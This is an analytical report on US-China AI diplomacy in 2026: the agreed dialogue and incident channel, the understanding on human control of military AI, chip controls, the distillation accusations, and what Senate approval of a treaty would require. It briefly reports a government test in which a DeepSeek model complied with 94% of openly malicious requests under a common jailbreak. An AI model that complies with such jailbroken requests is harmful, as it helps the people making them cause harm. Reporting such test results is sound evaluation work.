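As far as outsiders can tell, the United States and China are not negotiating binding safety standards for AI. President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. American officials say the two leaders also reached an understanding about military decisions. The two governments' accounts of these meetings do not always match.

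### What the two leaders agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but not AI.

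China had a new reason to want the talks. In April, Anthropic had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Beijing at first suspected hype, but then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Even so, the Associated Press reported in mid-September that the dialogue had made little progress.

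Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced the two governments' most closely matching announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council announced the same two things in almost the same words but called the technology AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

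Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months later, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier hotlines between the two countries have not always worked. The Straits Times recalls that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

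The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been a small step towards a common standard, but there seems to be no public record of what either side shared.

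China's account of the Shenzhen talks is general. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its summary, China also promised greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published a summary by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, so the American account comes mostly from interviews.

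- Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
- Trump told NBC that the leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

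VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. Bessent's version covers far more military decisions but is less well documented.

None of these results passes any of the four tests of an enforceable rule. They create no legal duty, no outsider checks compliance or penalises a breach, and the wording is too loose. A general could call an operation minor, or approve a machine's list of targets in seconds and still count as the human involved. "Minimum guardrails" has no content so far, so it is even vaguer than the White House accord with American companies.

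The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the breach as an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the channel requires the two sides only to accept that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other. The channel might also lead to a proper reporting rule, because officials who use it will have to decide which incidents count.

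Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. They seem to have no public plan to negotiate binding AI rules there. Trade is more urgent. The deadline for extending the trade truce is 10 January, and in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, an economist said Xi's team should "negotiate night and day" before the summit to prevent more American export controls.

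### The American case against binding rules

Trump often says that the country leading in AI "wins", and that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

The fear of losing the lead is a good argument against a strict law that binds only American companies, but a weaker one against a common rule, because Chinese developers would have to wait for their tests too. Under a common rule, the United States would lose its lead only if China cheated or if the rule slowed American companies more. The argument against a common rule therefore depends heavily on distrust, and especially on the claim that nobody can verify compliance.

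Trump's adviser David Sacks says China has "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI. The Straits Times describes a narrower objection by Beijing to measures that could keep it from catching up. A government with that objection could still accept a limit that left it room to catch up.

American critics also worry about what a global rule would contain. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a Chinese standard under which developers sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. If other countries copied such rules, Chinese models would already comply, while American companies would have to build a separate model for each market, leave those markets, or censor their products.

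A treaty could largely avoid this problem by covering only loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Wong and Fedasiuk still want Washington to help write international rules, because otherwise China will write them. Their argument undermines a blanket refusal to negotiate, though it doesn't show that the rules should be binding.

Trump has since sounded more open to modest regulation. Before the September summit, he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China wanted the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, he mentioned guardrails and said both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

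This is hard to reconcile with his attack on "globalist" rules that same week. Perhaps he would accept light national rules that each government writes for itself. Similar laws in both countries might be enough in an assurance game, where each side will test if it expects the other to. But neither government could hold the other to its rules.

### A lead first, then an agreement

Some Americans want both a larger lead and an agreement. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed from that position. It says that in a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to skip tests and governments would hesitate to regulate.

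The paper also presents evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's testing centre found that a DeepSeek model from May 2025 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Newer DeepSeek models may do better.

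A long lead over China would probably make an agreement safer for the United States. Inspectors would have more time to discover a secret project before it caught up, which is what matters in Li Gan's model of a pause. But a long lead might also make an agreement less likely. A government two years ahead has less reason to accept limits on its own companies, and its rival has more reason to refuse a deal that keeps it behind. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, so it has an interest in prioritizing the lead.

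Bessent takes a similar position in office. He leads the American side of the dialogue, but he also calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Amodei told CBS that the longer-term aim should be a joint "speed limit" on AI progress, though he thought agreeing on one would be very difficult.

### The Chinese case

Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's September essay, which proposed slowing China's progress as well as cooperating with it. The foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Associated Press.

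China has a serious argument against agreeing to slow down while it is behind, because the agreement would preserve the American lead. If the United States also keeps advanced chips from China, China would be giving up two ways of catching up, research and hardware, in return for an American promise of restraint. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem.

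Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media also said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies". The United States cannot meet this condition with an accord that its companies are free to ignore. China could not meet it either, because its Framework 3.0 is only guidance. A US federal law on frontier models would therefore remove one Chinese objection and allow Washington to ask for a similar law in return.

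Lee writes that Beijing wants to regulate AI agents and deploy them quickly at the same time, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. Some people close to the government emphasise cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there is "a growing need" for it.

### What Beijing has proposed instead

China has been much more enthusiastic than the United States about global AI governance in general. It proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan in 2024 to help other countries build AI capacity, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan.

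The three documents contain principles and plans for cooperation, but none obliges a developer to test a model or a government to admit an inspector. The new organisation's stated purpose is to promote global AI governance, and it is not known to have any power to inspect or penalise anyone. The United States, which has the most advanced developers, is not a member.

Wong and Fedasiuk point out that China's proposals emphasise respect for national sovereignty and political systems. A government could use that principle to keep inspectors out of its data centres, although China has accepted foreign inspectors in its chemical plants. They also acknowledge that China's engagement may be "more performative than substantive". Washington could test this by proposing a narrow rule with inspections and seeing whether Beijing negotiates. As long as Washington rejects global regulation outright, Beijing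 gives up very little by supporting it.

Chinese technical standards may matter more in practice. In 2025 China submitted 505 proposals to the two main international standards bodies, many of them on AI and the internet. A later treaty or national law could make such standards compulsory, including how they define a proper test.

### An equal rule with unequal effects

Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale of capability, the best Chinese model scores 90, and each country gains 10 points a year. China is then a year behind. The table shows how four rules would change the gap after two years.

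| Rule | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Both countries advance at half speed | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Both countries stop | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Nobody may go above 105 | 105 | 105 | 0 |

The half-speed rule favours the US despite looking neutral, because China would need two years instead of one to cover the 10 points. A ceiling would eliminate the American lead. So Washington has reason to prefer a speed limit and Beijing a ceiling, even if both care equally about safety. A speed limit that applied only to models better than any existing one would also favour China, because China could advance at full speed until it caught up.

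Testing rules would change the ranking less, but they would still take up a larger share of computing power at developers with fewer chips. If a full set of tests occupies 1,000 chips for eight weeks, a developer with 100,000 chips gives up 1% of its computing power during that time, and one with 10,000 gives up 10%. Chinese developers are more likely to be the ones with fewer chips. According to a forecast that Anthropic cites, the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have only 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would also hurt Chinese companies more, since many of them rely on open models to win users abroad.

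Negotiators could reduce these differences by starting with tests, incident reports and the security of model weights, and by lending smaller developers computing power for the tests. Paul Triolo, a specialist in DigiChina's forum, suggests that Washington consider giving China a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. This might mean letting Chinese operators use a powerful American model to find flaws in their own infrastructure, which would address the fear that Lee describes. But the same model could also help attackers find flaws, so Washington would have to limit what the model could examine.

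Special treatment for China would face opposition in Washington. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting new commitments for developing countries. President Clinton never asked the Senate to approve the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits only for rich countries. Drafting can make a testing rule roughly fair, but a limit on the pace of AI development requires the two governments to decide how large a lead each can accept, which only a political change could make possible.

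### The chip restrictions of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that set new limits on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres and increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was helping to cut China off from computing power while he prepared to discuss AI safety with Beijing. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

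Washington could reply that rivals often restrict technology exports to each other and still agree on limits. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for decades through the CoCom committee, yet Washington and Moscow still agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. This precedent only partly supports the argument. By then the two had roughly comparable nuclear forces, so neither was asking the other to stay behind, whereas American chip controls are meant to keep China behind.

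A better answer is to include chips in the agreement by selling China more advanced ones for monitored data centres. Some Chinese officials might still refuse, since they have already discouraged purchases of the H200. Lee describes a struggle between security hawks, who want China to rely on American chips only temporarily, and officials who want to relieve the shortage now.

American politics is also moving against this bargain. Bessent says the H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats are signalling they will press for stricter controls on advanced AI chips after the new Congress takes office in January. Treaty drafters can propose an exchange, but it would need the support of the President and Congress.

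### The distillation accusation

On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless", The Straits Times reports.

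Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, and Anthropic, which makes the same complaint, competes with the companies it accuses. Chinese regulators have questioned DeepSeek and Moonshot about routing users' prompts through Claude, which suggests they suspected the companies of using an American model, but not necessarily of copying it.

The accusation matters for a treaty, apart from any theft of commercial value. A developer that trains a model on a rival's outputs can reach a given capability with less training compute, so the model might fall below the threshold for testing. It may also lack the original's safeguards. And if Beijing knew what the companies were doing and let them continue, American senators will ask why it would stop them from breaking a treaty.

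China could reply that no treaty forbids distillation and that a company's breach of a rival's terms of service is weak evidence of how a government treats its international obligations. That is a reasonable point about past conduct, but the problem with the threshold would remain. The treaty could solve it by requiring tests for any model that performs above a set level, however its developer trained it. It could also require developers to identify large customers and tell one another about suspicious accounts, although a determined company could spread its requests over thousands of small accounts.

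These measures would deal with most of the danger from an untested copy, but they would not compensate the American developer or restore trust. Beijing would have to investigate a credible complaint and punish the company if the evidence supported it. American agencies would have to give Chinese investigators enough evidence, and they may be unwilling to share evidence obtained by spying.

### Sixty-seven senators

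The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Two years later it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, with 48 votes in favour. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect every small explosion, and an AI treaty would face similar doubts about small training runs.

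A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties by making an executive agreement, but if the president acts without Congress, the next one can abandon the deal just as easily, as Trump did in 2018 with Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran. Beijing would have little reason to make lasting concessions in return for a promise that might not outlast one presidency.

Congress can instead approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did for the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on offensive missiles. This needs a majority in both houses and, in practice, usually 60 senators to end debate, whereas a treaty needs 67 senators but no vote in the House of Representatives. The law approving the agreement could also impose duties on AI companies.

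Senate approval would not make an agreement much harder to leave. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it without asking for another vote. The domestic law implementing the agreement may matter more, because Congress could write it so that American developers' duties, including testing, continued after a withdrawal. Repealing the law would take another vote in both houses, though a hostile president could still tell regulators not to enforce it.
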